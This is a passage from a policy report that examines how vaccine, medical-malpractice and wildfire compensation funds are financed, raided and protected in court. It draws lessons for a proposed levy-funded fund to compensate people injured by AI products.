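In 2024 the tax almost covered the program's spending, so nearly all of the interest was added to the balance. In 2025 tax receipts fell by almost half, and the fund grew only because of its interest. A single year's receipts can reflect the timing of payments, but the next fiscal year began in much the same way. Rizek reports $18.3 million in tax and $30.5 million in investment income for October and November 2025.

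Most of the fund's spending goes to claimants and their lawyers. According to HRSA, these payments came to $207 million in fiscal 2025, including $64 million for lawyers. From 2010 to 2025 the yearly total stayed between $174 million and $282 million, with a standard deviation of about 13% of the average. That is more variation than the 2% in the hypothetical example, which had many more claims, but it is still easy to budget for.

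Spending stayed steady partly by luck, because the average award to a claimant fell from about $1 million in 2010 to $138,000 in 2025 while the number of awards grew from 172 to 1,037. Adults with reactions to flu vaccines, which the program has covered since 2005, now bring most of the petitions. In 2017, HHS also added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections to the Table, which cost much less to compensate than a child's brain damage. If the new claims had been as serious as the old ones, the program would have spent more than $1 billion in 2025.

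### Lending the balance to the government

The fund keeps nearly all its money in US Treasury securities. On September 30, 2024, about a quarter of it was in securities that matured the next day, and the rest matured within 16 months. The fund could therefore raise cash quickly.

When the fund buys a security, it gets a binding claim on the Treasury, which spends the cash on current government expenses. The White House's *Federal Borrowing and Debt* (2026), a chapter of the president's budget documents, points out that an equal Treasury liability offsets this claim. The Treasury will eventually have to pay it by collecting revenue or borrowing. The government as a whole has therefore set nothing aside for vaccine injuries, even though the fund has $4.7 billion in savings.

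Lending the fund's money to the Treasury leaves as much for claimants as before, provided the Treasury repays it with interest. Some taxpayers would still call this diversion, since the vaccine tax has helped to pay for unrelated spending such as highways and fighter jets. The 2025 accounts suggest that the Treasury is paying what it owes. The program spent about $120 million more than the vaccine tax brought in, and the Treasury covered the gap with part of the interest it owed. The remaining interest, about $49 million, increased the fund's balance. By contrast, the states that took money from medical injury funds left those funds with less.

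There is still a political risk, because Congress controls both the Treasury's debt to the fund and the rules for claiming from it. If Congress made it harder to qualify for compensation, the Treasury might never have to repay much of the balance. An independent trust could buy the same securities on the open market. The government would still spend the cash, but it would owe the money to an outside investor, whose right to repayment would not depend on how many people qualified.

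### Prudent reserve or underpayment?

The balance at the end of fiscal 2025 would cover more than 18 years of spending at that year's rate, even with no further tax or interest. It is also much larger than the estimated cost of pending claims. By August 1, 2026, claimants had filed 30,096 petitions and the program had decided 26,670, leaving about 3,400. Payments in 2025, including lawyers' fees, came to roughly $200,000 per award. If every pending petition succeeded at that cost, the fund would pay about $680 million. Three more years of payments at the 2025 rate, to cover people already vaccinated who have not yet filed, would add $620 million. The fund would still have more than $3 billion under current eligibility rules.

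The strongest evidence of underpayment is the $250,000 cap, which Congress has never raised. Matching its 1988 value would require a cap of around $680,000 today. Parents whose child dies receive the same amount as parents did in 1988, while the fund earns interest on the difference. Raising the cap to match inflation might not cost very much, because the average award is well below the cap and most claimants would see no change. If a tenth of the people who received awards in 2025 were each paid another $430,000, the extra cost would be about $45 million, slightly less than the fund's growth that year.

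The program is also slow, taking two to three years on average to decide a claim. KFF calculates that petitions rose from 466 a year in fiscal 2005–2014 to 1,238 a year in 2015–2025, but the law still allows only eight special masters. The program can't simply use its surplus to hire more staff, because Congress must separately approve administrative spending from the trust fund. The 2026 spending plan in OpenOMB's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Trust Fund* provides only about $15 million for HRSA's administration. Claimants can therefore wait months for a medical review even though the fund holds billions of dollars for awards.

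Rejection rates are weaker evidence. The program has dismissed about half of all petitions over its lifetime, but about a third of those dismissals came in 2011 and 2012, mostly when it cleared a backlog of autism claims. About 85% of the 1,713 petitions decided between June 2024 and November 2025 resulted in compensation, according to *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025). HHS had conceded fewer than half of the successful ones. Success rates vary a lot by vaccine. Among petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, about 86% of decided flu vaccine claims succeeded, compared with 25% for the HPV vaccine. These rates also leave out injured people who never filed.

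The program seems to underpay bereaved families and the most seriously injured, and to make nearly everyone wait, but it doesn't turn most claimants away. Giving the surplus back to manufacturers through a lower tax would be hard to justify while the cap stays where it is. Spending all of the surplus would eliminate the interest that now pays for much of the program. At 2025 levels of receipts and spending, a fund with no balance would need a tax of about $1.44 instead of 75 cents.

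A bill introduced in Congress would increase both the fund's payouts and its revenue. PRIA's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) summarizes the proposal by Representative Lloyd Doggett, which would increase awards, raise the vaccine tax and bring COVID-19 vaccines into the program. KFF notes that several earlier attempts to modernize the program failed.

### What a longer list of injuries could cost

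The case for a large reserve is stronger if the eligibility rules might change. Congress has to tax a vaccine before the program can cover it, so each new vaccine brings in some money. But HHS can add an injury to the Table without raising more money. To do so, it has to consult an advisory commission, allow 180 days for public comment and be ready to defend the change in court.

An earlier wave of autism claims shows how much money the eligibility rules can save. Public concern about a now-discredited link between vaccines and autism led to thousands of petitions in the early 2000s. The program examined the evidence in a special proceeding and found no causal link. It dismissed 4,342 petitions of all kinds in 2011 and 2012, and the fund paid about $21 million in lawyers' fees for dismissed cases from 2011 to 2013. Compensating all the dismissed petitions from 2011 and 2012 at the average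 award for 2011 would have cost about $3.7 billion.

Kennedy has argued for covering autism. In September 2025, Bloomberg Law's *RFK Jr. Mulls Adding Autism Symptoms to Vaccine Injury List* (2025) reported that the administration was looking for ways to let people with autism claim. HHS later removed a government web page stating that vaccines do not cause autism, and in January 2026 it dismissed half of the advisory commission. No credible evidence links vaccines to autism. As of early December 2026, HHS does not appear to have published a formal proposal to cover it.

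*Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026), an essay by the law professor Peter Grossi in The Regulatory Review, estimates that covering only "profound" autism, the most severe form, would lead to more than $30 billion a year in new awards. Children already diagnosed would add almost $100 billion under the standard time limit for claims, or $250 billion under a provision that reaches back eight years. According to KFF Health News, the estimate of almost $100 billion assumes that up to 48,000 children might qualify immediately, at an average of $2 million each.

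At those costs, compensating 2% to 5% of past cases would empty the fund. The Regulatory Review's *Adding Autism Claims to the VICP Would Likely Destroy It* (2025) adds that the law allows payment only from the trust fund, so the Treasury would not cover a shortfall. Americans receive about 300 million vaccinations a year, so $30 billion is about $100 per vaccination.

Inside Health Policy reported that a vaccine litigation expert considered the estimate inflated and based on faulty assumptions. The cost would depend heavily on how HHS defined the injury. The current Table requires a seizure within days of certain vaccinations as a first step towards a brain injury claim, and keeping that requirement would exclude most autistic children. Grossi wants HHS to test possible definitions against medical records before proposing one. Even a tenth of the estimate, $3 billion a year, would be about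 12 times what the program spends now.

HHS could also increase the number of claims without changing the Table. In October 2026 it announced a clinic for vaccine injuries at the National Institutes of Health, a new monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Better reporting might help people with genuine injuries file in time, but it might also encourage more petitions over illnesses that happened to follow a vaccination.

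### COVID-19 vaccines and a program with no levy

People injured by COVID-19 vaccines have to use a different program, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP). Congress set it up in 2005 for vaccines and drugs used in public health emergencies, and gave their manufacturers immunity from most lawsuits. Claimants have one year to file. HHS staff decide the claims without a judge, and the program pays no lawyers' fees. A claimant who loses can ask HHS to reconsider but can't appeal to a court.

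The program was tiny before the pandemic. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, counted 491 claims in its first decade and 13,333 in response to COVID-19. By June 2024 HHS had decided only a quarter of all claims, according to GAO's *COVID-19*, a report on the program. It has since worked through many more. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives these totals as of June 1, 2026:

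| | Claims |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,760 |
| Decided | 8,004 |
| Denied | 7,855 |
| Found eligible | 149 |
| Paid | 90 |
| Still waiting | 6,756 |

Fewer than 2% of decided claims qualified for compensation. Payments totaled a little over $13 million when KFF counted them, and one award of $5.9 million made up nearly half of that. About three-quarters of the people paid received less than $10,000.

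CICP has no dedicated tax and depends on money that Congress appropriates each year. During the pandemic, Congress allowed but did not require HHS to move emergency money into the program's account. KFF found little public information about how much the account holds, if anything. A tax of 75 cents on each of the roughly 670 million COVID-19 vaccine doses given by May 2023 would have raised about $500 million. The federal government bought most of the doses, however, so it would probably have paid most of the tax.

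CICP's low success rate has causes besides the lack of a levy. CICP requires stronger proof than VICP, and some claimants never sent the required medical records. COVID-19 vaccines also have no injury table, so staff have to assess causation case by case. According to tdefender, a newsletter sympathetic to people who say the vaccines injured them, HHS planned to propose a table in November 2026 but missed its target (*HHS Misses November Target for COVID Vaccine Injury Table Proposal*). More money would speed up decisions if HHS spent it on reviewers, but claimants would still face the same standard of proof.

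### A vaccine-style levy for AI

A small charge can pay for many injuries if enough people use the product. VICP compensates about two people for every million doses, so at $200,000 per award, including lawyers' fees, the cost is roughly 40 cents a dose. A similar levy on AI, set at 25 cents a year for each of a billion users, could raise $250 million a year, about as much as VICP spends. Developers could collect it through subscriptions or pay it themselves for free users, but it would be hard to count people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

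The injuries would be harder to count than the users. A vaccination happens on a known date and usually leaves a medical record, and most injuries on the Table have to appear within hours or weeks. Someone who becomes delusional after months of conversations with a chatbot has no equivalent date. Suicide and psychosis were common before chatbots existed, and many of the people affected will have used one recently simply because chatbot use is so widespread. Nearly 50,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Presuming that AI had caused a tenth of those deaths, and paying $250,000 for each, would cost about $1.25 billion a year. Without a presumption, families would have to prove causation one case at a time, as most CICP claimants do.

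Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, which regulators approved in August 2026, came under VICP automatically because the program already covered seasonal flu vaccines as a category, according to the blog thevaccinecourt (2026) in *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?*. An AI fund would also need broad categories, since developers release new models too often for a legislature to approve each one. But a new model might do things its predecessor couldn't, and the fund would cover it at a levy based on the older model's claims.

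An AI fund could avoid one weakness of the vaccine program by linking eligibility to revenue. The law creating the fund could require an independent cost estimate before anyone adds an injury to the list of covered injuries, and could raise the levy automatically if the estimate exceeds the surplus. But the fund would still have to pay for past injuries. If a new rule covered people harmed over the previous eight years, the fund would owe them money at once but take years to collect the higher levy.

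## When states took money from medical injury funds

Doctors and hospitals buy ordinary malpractice insurance up to a limit set by law, and a patients' compensation fund pays what a patient is owed above that limit. Doctors and hospitals pay the fund an assessment every year. At least eight states have such a fund, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Injured Patients and Families Compensation Fund* (2025).

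Wisconsin created its medical injury fund in 1975. Health care providers there must carry $1 million of insurance per claim, and the fund covers without limit any economic loss above that, such as medical bills and lost income. By June 2024 it had paid $985.6 million on 699 claims, and 52 of those claims accounted for nearly half the money. Claims can take 20 years to be paid, so the fund has to hold money for injuries that nobody has reported yet.

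### Wisconsin's $200 million

In October 2007, Wisconsin legislators passed a budget that moved $200 million from the state's medical injury compensation fund to its Medical Assistance Trust Fund, which helps pay for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The compensation fund's statute described it as an "irrevocable trust" and barred the state from using its money for any purpose other than the fund's. The budget included a clause beginning "notwithstanding" that overrode this restriction.

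Legislators said they needed the money for other health programs, according to American Medical News (2011). But the same budget reduced Medicaid's support from general revenue by $200 million, so the transfer gave Medicaid no extra money overall, though it may have spared the program a cut.

Most of the fund's money was in long-term investments, so it didn't have the cash. When the first installment of $71.5 million came due, the state temporarily took $51.3 million from another of its funds to cover the shortfall and charged the compensation fund interest. By June 2009 the fund owed $76.8 million on a state loan, and its board raised providers' assessments by an average of 9.9% for the following year.

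Whether the fund had a surplus depends on which liabilities are counted. In June 2007 it held $798.5 million, more than all the claims it had paid in its history. But its accounts showed liabilities of roughly $700 million, nearly all of which were estimated payments for injuries that had already happened. That left net assets of $94.4 million, less than half of what the state took. Two years later the fund had a deficit of $109 million.

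Michael Morgan, the state official who carried out the transfer, argued that the state could take everything except the money needed for claims already filed. By that definition, much of the reserve was surplus. The definition is a poor one for this kind of fund because it would have set aside nothing for a patient injured in 2006 who had not yet filed.

However, the estimates seem to have been far too high. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Injured Patients and Families Compensation Fund* (2010) noted that a review had found them "reasonable, although conservative". From the end of 2007 to June 2024, the fund paid about $320 million in claims, including claims for injuries that happened after the transfer. This was less than half of the roughly $700 million in its 2007 accounts, so the state could probably have kept the $200 million without leaving any patients unpaid.

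Nobody could have been sure of this in 2007. The state supreme court had struck down Wisconsin's limit on noneconomic damages, such as payments for suffering, in 2005. Legislators set a new limit of $750,000 in 2006, but the court did not uphold it until 2018.

### Who owned the money?

The Wisconsin Medical Society, the state's largest association of doctors, sued three days after the budget passed. Both sides accepted that the state had taken the money for public use and paid nothing for it. They disagreed about whether the doctors owned anything that the state could take.

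A trial judge decided that doctors had no property right in the fund, because they could not sell a share of it, borrow against it or ask for a refund, and they had already received the insurance coverage they paid for. In July 2010 the state supreme court reversed that decision by five votes to two.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Wisconsin Medical Society, Inc. v. Morgan* rests on trust law. A formal trust needs property, a trustee who manages it, and beneficiaries to whom the trustee owes duties. The fund had hundreds of millions of dollars managed by a board, and its statute named health care providers and people with valid claims as the only beneficiaries. Beneficiaries have equitable title, so they are the real owners even though the trustee controls the assets. Wisconsin's constitution forbids the state to take private property without compensation, so the transfer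 was unconstitutional.

The majority said this ownership entitled providers to have the fund kept intact and its investment income used to hold down their assessments. Providers and patients were both entitled to have the fund pay awards. Patients depend on these payments more than doctors do, because Wisconsin law limits a doctor's liability to their own insurance even if the fund is empty, in which case someone with a $10 million award could collect only $1 million.

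Morgan pointed out that the budget also promised the fund up to $100 million if it couldn't pay its claims. The court called this promise "illusory" because the state had set no money aside and legislators could withdraw the promise at any time. The court ordered the state to return the $200 million with lost earnings and interest. By July 2011 the state had committed to repaying the fund.

Chief Justice Abrahamson (2010) dissented in *Wisconsin Medical Society, Inc. v. Morgan*. She saw the fund as compulsory state insurance, and argued that people who buy insurance do not own the premiums they have paid. She noted that Wisconsin also has "trust funds" for transportation and conservation, and that legislators regularly move money out of them. She also argued that a trust requires someone who intends to create it, whereas doctors paid into this fund because they could otherwise lose their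 licenses.

The dissent's best evidence came from 2003, when legislators rewrote the fund's statute. An early draft gave providers and claimants "contractual rights" in the fund's assets. Legislators deleted those words and described the trust as "irrevocable" instead. According to the drafting records, this would not stop a future legislature from amending the law, which suggests that they did not mean to bind later legislatures. But the dissent's reading gives the word "irrevocable" almost no effect, and the majority had reason to think that doctors and patients could rely on it.

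It is unclear how far the ruling protects other funds. According to lawyers and others who spoke anonymously to Wisconsin Law Journal (2010), it seems to restrict taking money from similar funds but does not put every state fund off limits.

### Pennsylvania's $100 million

Pennsylvania's Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error (Mcare) fund pays up to $500,000 on top of a provider's $500,000 of insurance. Unlike Wisconsin's fund, it is supposed to hold very little money. Each year's assessments repay the previous year's claims, expenses and loans, and add a 10% reserve. Saylor (2013) explains in *The Hospital & Healthsystem Association of Pennsylvania v. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* that the fund sets aside no money for injuries that have not yet led to a payment.

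Mcare nevertheless built up a large balance because state officials did not subtract each year's surplus from the next year's assessments, according to the American Medical Association's *Physician medical liability funds protected from state raids*. In October 2009, after a budget impasse of about 100 days, legislators moved $100 million of that balance to the state's general fund.

Hospitals and doctors sued within days and asked a court to freeze the money. The state's lawyers replied that the state could put the $100 million back if it lost. The court agreed and called the providers' fear that the state might not do so "pure speculation". The money left the fund on October 30. On appeal, the state's lawyers argued that the state had no power to return the money. The state supreme court refused to consider this argument because the state had already won a ruling by saying the opposite.

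The providers won in the Commonwealth Court, a lower state court, in April 2010. By law, Mcare's money could be spent only on Mcare's purposes, and whatever remained when the fund closed would go back to providers. The judges held that this gave providers a vested right, which a later law could not take away. But in 2013 the state's supreme court held that legislators may redirect surplus money from a special fund once the fund's purpose has been met, according to *Hosp. & Healthsystem Ass'n of Pa. v. Commonwealth of Pa. (Summary)*, by the health care law firm Horty Springer. Whether Mcare's $100 million was surplus in that sense was a separate question.

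Providers did worse with a second account, which had helped pay for discounts on their Mcare assessments. The same 2009 legislation took $708 million from it. In *Pa. Medical Society v. Pennsylvania* (2012), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled that the law had allowed the state's budget secretary to move money from this account into Mcare but had not required it, so providers had no right to any of the money.

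They also sued over the assessments, arguing that officials had overcharged them for years. In 2013 the Commonwealth Court agreed that officials had to subtract any leftover balance from the next year's bill. This stopped officials from keeping a cushion, which they might have preferred. Judge Leavitt said that "stability is not a value expressed in the MCare act", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Court Sides With Hospitals, Doctors on Malpractice Fund* (2013). The fund could borrow if it ran short.

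The state appealed, but the parties settled both disputes in October 2014, before any court had made a final ruling on whether the $100 million was surplus. Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Agrees to $200M Settlement in Medical Malpractice Fund Case* (2014) reports that the settlement gave providers $139 million in refunds and a $61 million cut in assessments. The first 16,000 refund checks went out in March 2016, more than six years after the transfer, according to the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Refund Process*.

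### Urgent uses for idle money

Legislators in both states had a reasonable case for using the money. Pennsylvania's constitution requires a balanced budget, and the state had many uninsured adults. Insurance Journal (2009) describes a stalemate between the governor and Republican lawmakers over expanding coverage for these adults, while hundreds of millions of dollars that doctors wanted for Mcare sat unspent. An uninsured person may need treatment this year, while some of a fund's claimants will not need its money for a decade or more. If the fund later runs short, the state can raise assessments on doctors and hospitals, who can usually afford it better than the uninsured can. Wisconsin's experience also suggests that cautious estimates can leave large sums unused for many years.

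Contributors replied that such transfers made doctors pay for programs that benefit the whole public. The Wisconsin Medical Society called the 2007 transfer an illegal tax. According to Insurance Journal (2010), Judge Johnny Butler wrote in one of the Pennsylvania cases that providers would have to pay higher assessments later, which would turn their earlier discounts into "mere payment deferrals". A general tax would have spread the cost of health coverage more widely and openly.

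Claimants have a stronger objection, because Wisconsin had restricted their right to sue when it set up the fund. If the fund fails, they cannot collect the full award from the doctor or vote to raise the assessments. The state also owed the fund nothing for the $200 million it took until the court intervened, whereas the vaccine fund's Treasury securities are government debt from the start.

A legislature can avoid the legal fight by authorizing other uses when it creates the fund. One AI scheme, for example, would spend its fees on research. Claimants would know what to expect, but they would still be competing with those other uses for the money.

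### Families refused care in Florida

A fund that is protected from legislators may still fail to get its money to injured people. Florida created the Birth-Related Neurological Injury Compensation Association (NICA) in 1988, after warnings that high insurance costs were driving obstetricians out of the state. Parents of a baby born with severe brain damage generally lose the right to sue the doctor. In return, NICA is supposed to pay for the child's medical care for life.

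In 2021 the Miami Herald and the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that NICA was refusing families much of what they needed. Parents said it had refused requests ranging from nutritional supplements to wheelchair-accessible vans. NICA also made families apply to Medicaid before it would pay. ProPublica's *A Program Promised to Pay for Brain-Damaged Infants' Care* describes a boy with breathing problems whose mother waited months for treatments that his doctor thought might keep him out of the hospital. The Miami Herald reported that another mother brought a thick binder of reimbursement paperwork to the state legislature and told lawmakers about a "manipulative culture of claims denial".

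NICA had built a large investment portfolio while doing this. Its income had exceeded its expenses until 2021, even though assessments had stayed the same since 1988: $5,000 a year for participating obstetricians, $250 for other doctors and $50 per birth for hospitals. According to the Miami Herald's *Rising costs of care could strain funding for Florida program* (2024), refusing claims helped keep it that way, and the directors had mostly looked after doctors and insurers.

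Florida's legislature voted unanimously for reform in 2021. The law retroactively raised the initial payment to parents from $100,000 to $250,000 and the death benefit from $10,000 to $50,000, according to the Florida Chief Financial Officer's *CFO Patronis Issues Statement on NICA Reform Bill Approval* (2021). It also gave a parent a seat on the board. State officials replaced the directors, and the executive director resigned. In 2022 NICA, without admitting liability, paid $51 million plus interest to settle a federal lawsuit over costs it allegedly pushed onto Medicaid.

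Better care showed that NICA had less money to spare than its balance suggested. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2026) gives these figures:

| NICA | June 2020 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of an open claim | $3.68 million | $5.42 million |
| Open claims | 225 | 261 |

Estimated liabilities for claims rose by $660.5 million over those five years, while annual assessments rose by only $10.2 million. By June 2025 NICA had a little over $1.5 billion in assets and $1.7 billion in liabilities, a deficit of $189.3 million. Longer lives and rising medical prices explain part of the increase in liabilities, but NICA had also looked wealthier than it was partly because it hadn't provided some care.

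This is a long-term funding shortfall, and NICA is in no immediate danger of running out of cash. In 2024 it spent $72 million and collected $36.8 million in assessments, and investment income covers much of the gap. The more immediate danger was a rule that barred it from accepting new families if its liabilities exceeded its money in hand plus the next year's income. NICA came within $2 million of that limit in September 2023, after rising interest rates had cut the value of its investments. If it had crossed the limit, new families could have sued their doctors, which the program was created to prevent.

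A law that the governor approved in June 2026 relaxed the rule. NICA now counts as sound if its assets cover 90% of estimated liabilities, excluding any extra allowance for uncertainty. In June 2025 its assets covered about 89% of reported liabilities, though the ratio under the new rule would be higher if that liability figure includes such an allowance. When NICA falls below 90%, regulators must first charge casualty insurers and then, if necessary, raise assessments on doctors and hospitals. NICA stops accepting new claims only if both measures fall short. The law also bars the board from adding costly benefits while NICA runs an annual cash deficit, so families could again bear part of the cost of a shortage.

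### Protections for an AI fund

A later legislature can override a law that reserves a fund's money for injured people. The Wisconsin and New Hampshire transfers failed in court because contributors had constitutionally protected rights. New Hampshire had tried to take money from a malpractice insurance association whose policies entitled doctors to share in its earnings. The court therefore treated the transfer as a breach of contract, by three votes to two, according to Modern Healthcare (2010).

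| Protection | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trust with named beneficiaries | Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2010 | State ordered to repay, 5–2 |
| Contract with contributors | New Hampshire Supreme Court, 2010 | Transfer struck down, 3–2 |
| Duty to return leftover money | Pennsylvania courts, 2010–2014 | Providers won in the lower court, then settled |
| Separate board | Wisconsin, 2007 | Did not stop the transfer |
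| State promise to cover a shortfall | Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2010 | Court gave it no weight |
| Custody outside the treasury | Not decided in these cases | Unknown |

A state AI fund would probably be safest with both an irrevocable trust that names its beneficiaries and a written contract with each developer. Small differences in wording could matter a great deal. In Pennsylvania's dispute with its doctors, $708 million depended on the difference between "may" and "must". The kind of levy also matters. The majority in the Wisconsin case stressed that the money came from compulsory payments by health care providers. Developers would find it harder to argue that they owned the proceeds of an AI levy if it were an ordinary tax paid into the general treasury.

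A federal fund would be harder to protect. The US Constitution's ban on laws that impair contracts applies to the states but not to Congress. Developers and claimants could still argue that Congress had taken their property, but federal courts would not have to accept Wisconsin's view of who owns a fund.

Giving contributors property rights also affects who benefits from a surplus. In Wisconsin, the fund's net position had reached $1.3 billion by June 2021, and the board waived assessments for three years while patients' noneconomic damages remained capped at $750,000. The medical society defended the balance as protection against unexpected cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Wisconsin medical malpractice fund surplus exceeds recommended total by $406M*. An AI fund built the same way could return money to developers while underpaying the people they injured. Its trust deed could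 instead require the trustees to pay claimants in full and raise any outdated caps before reducing the levy.

Mcare's formula suits routine claims but not catastrophes. Under it, Fund B, the hypothetical fund for a $100 billion disaster, would collect almost nothing because it would have no claims to repay in a typical year. A refund rule for such a fund should apply only to money above a target based on the size of the disaster.

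A separate board gives a fund only limited protection. Wisconsin's board had the power and the duty to defend the trust in court, but the doctors were the ones who sued, and they named the board as a defendant. The state insurance commissioner or a deputy chairs that board. In Florida, NICA's board was formally outside the state government and still failed the families. Trustees for an AI fund would need to be independent of both the legislature and the developers, with some seats reserved for claimants' representatives.

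Keeping the money outside the treasury would mainly delay a state from taking it. Pennsylvania's money was gone 17 days after the providers sued. A private bank holding it as trustee could have refused to release it until a court ruled. But custody alone doesn't determine who owns the money. NICA holds its own deposits, yet Florida law declares them state funds.

Even the strongest of these protections covers only promises already made. The Wisconsin majority accepted that legislators could probably close the fund to future injuries, as long as the state met its obligations to people already hurt. A legislature under pressure from AI companies could do the same, and anyone injured afterwards would have no claim on the money.

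## California's wildfire fund and the fire that could exhaust it

California's wildfire fund reimburses three large electric utilities for damage from fires that their equipment starts. Only two fires qualified in its first five and a half years, and together they should cost it about $1.3 billion of a planned $21 billion. Claims from a third fire, in January 2025, could use up the rest.

### Liability without fault

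When a California utility's equipment starts a fire, the utility generally has to pay for the damage even if it ran the equipment carefully. The rule comes from inverse condemnation, a doctrine that treats the burned property as if the utility had taken it for public use. The owner can then demand compensation, as they could if the state had taken their land for a road.

The rule assumes that a utility can spread the cost among its customers. But the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, decides what a utility may charge and can refuse to let it pass the cost on. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest of the three companies, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because of claims from the fires of 2017 and 2018. People who had lost their homes had to seek payment alongside its other unsecured creditors. In 2026 a spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom was still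 saying that this must never happen again (Taylor, *California regulator calls wildfire liability system 'not sustainable' after reform deal fails*).

Governor Newsom signed AB 1054, the law that created the fund, in July 2019. The fund protects victims indirectly, by keeping utilities solvent. Victims claim from the utility, which pays them and then asks the fund to reimburse whatever it has paid above $1 billion for a year's fires. Reviewers check whether the utility settled the claims with "reasonable business judgment". For the 2021 Dixie fire, they have examined almost 25% of the claims above the threshold, or about 60% by value, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees the fund.

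### Where the $21 billion comes from

Shareholders and customers were each meant to provide about half of the money. The three utilities paid $7.5 billion at the start and together add $300 million a year. They may not pass any of this on to customers. The table splits the later annual payments in the same proportions as the first one.

| Utility | Initial payment | Total paid by June 2026 | Cost of its fires to the fund |
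|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | $4.8 billion | about $6.2 billion | about $1.3 billion |
| Southern California Edison | $2.4 billion | about $3.0 billion | $295 million recorded so far |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | $0.3 billion | about $0.4 billion | none |

Customers pay about $902 million a year through a charge on their electricity bills, which lasts until the end of 2035. Spread over 11.5 million customers, including businesses, that is about $78 each a year. The state can issue bonds backed by the charge, so the fund can spend the money before customers have paid it, but the state hasn't needed to do this yet. The fund borrowed $2 billion from the state in 2019 to get started and had repaid the loan by April 2023.

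### When a utility has to pay the fund back

After settling the claims from a fire, a utility asks the Public Utilities Commission to decide whether it acted prudently. The utility keeps the fund's money if the commission finds that it did; otherwise its shareholders have to repay some or all of the money, up to a legal cap. For Edison's 2025 fire, the cap is $4.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom's utilities commission moves to pass electricity rate hikes, other industry-friendly measures* (2026).

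The commission is now reviewing PG&E's conduct before the two earlier fires. A broken cable on PG&E's equipment started the Kincade fire in 2019, and a tree that fell on one of its lines started the Dixie fire. PG&E says its patrols had not identified that tree as a danger. Van Derbeken's *Ratepayers on the hook for $1.7 billion unpaid bill* reports that in November 2026 an administrative law judge proposed that customers pay all $1.7 billion in outstanding costs, on top of what the fund had already paid. The proposal rejects consumer advocates' argument that PG&E was negligent. The commission could adopt it in December. If it does, PG&E will probably owe the fund nothing.

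That decision would come seven years after the Kincade fire. A penalty that late may have little effect on the managers who decide how often to inspect a line, since many of them will have changed jobs by then.

### A fund with no fixed lifetime

The law sets no end date for the fund, but accounting rules require each utility to spread the cost of its contributions over the years of protection they buy, so each utility has to estimate how long the fund will last. In March 2026, PG&E and Edison were using an estimate of 20 years, and San Diego Gas & Electric was using 25.

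A forecast based on the record up to the end of 2024 would have had the fund lasting much longer. Over the fund's life to that point, the Kincade and Dixie fires had cost it an average of about $230 million a year. Its investments should earn more than $400 million in 2026, so a full fund could have paid claims at that rate indefinitely from its investment income. A useful forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how often a utility will start a fire far more expensive than those two, and on how much that fire will cost.

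In an April 2026 study for the legislature, the fund's administrator, the California Earthquake Authority, estimated that a fund would need $36 billion to have a 75% chance of lasting 20 years. The remaining 25% chance of running out is equivalent to about 1.4% a year. The original $21 billion was well short of that estimate.

Edison has not changed its 20-year estimate of the fund's life since the fire, and told investors in 2026 that it lacked the information to do so. But the fund's chief financial officer told the council in May that the fire could be a "terminal event".

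### The Eaton fire

The fire started below an Edison transmission tower in Eaton Canyon, near Los Angeles, during a severe windstorm on January 7, 2025. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 buildings, many of them in the town of Altadena.

The tower carried a line that Edison had not used since 1971. County and state investigators concluded in August 2026 that electricity had arced, or jumped through the air, at the tower, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison tower caused deadly Eaton fire that devastated Altadena, long-awaited investigation finds* (2026). It arced twice in quick succession. Burning material fell into dry vegetation, which caught fire in about 12 seconds, according to KSL's *Southern California Edison tower sparked devastating LA County's Eaton fire, report finds*.

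An unused, disconnected line can carry current because the magnetic field of a live line nearby can induce one. Edison's chief executive had called this "a leading hypothesis" more than a year earlier, in the Los Angeles Times' *Edison says dormant powerline is a leading theory* (2025).

Edison has not accepted legal responsibility. It argues that starting a fire is different from spreading it, and has sued Los Angeles County, a gas company and others for a share of the damages. Eighteen of the 19 people who died lived in west Altadena, where Edison alleges that evacuation warnings came too late, according to KIRO 7's *Utility's idle transmission tower caused 2025 Eaton fire that killed 19*. If these lawsuits succeed, the fund could have less to pay.

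A fire can qualify for the fund before investigators determine its cause if a utility settles a lawsuit blaming its equipment and a court then dismisses the case. Edison reported such a settlement in September 2025, almost 11 months before the official finding. An AI fund could use a similar rule to avoid long disputes over causation, but it would need a safeguard against companies settling doubtful claims because other people are paying. California's main safeguard is its review of settlements.

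### Settling with thousands of people

Edison opened a voluntary compensation program in October 2025 for people whose property was burned or damaged by smoke. By July 29, 2026, it had offered more than $775 million to nearly 5,500 claimants and paid out more than $375 million, according to Southern California Edison's *Nine Months In, Interest Continues in SCE's Wildfire Recovery Compensation Program* (2026). Payments ranged from $15,000 for a tenant to $15.1 million for an owner of several properties, according to CBS News' *SoCal Edison pays Eaton Fire victims more than $314 million*. The program stopped taking claims on November 30.

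Anyone who accepts an offer gives up the right to sue. Consumer advocates and victims' lawyers warn that the offers may cover only 53% to 73% of the cost of rebuilding, according to KESQ's *SCE's wildfire recovery program offers $700 million to over 5,000 fire victims* (2026). Edison says it bases the offers on settlements from past wildfire lawsuits. The lawyers stand to gain financially if people sue, and Edison if they settle cheaply. About 38,000 plaintiffs had sued by the autumn of 2026, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Lack of wildfire reform is having 'dire and escalating impacts'*. A test trial due to begin on January 25, 2027 may give a better idea of what the claims are worth.

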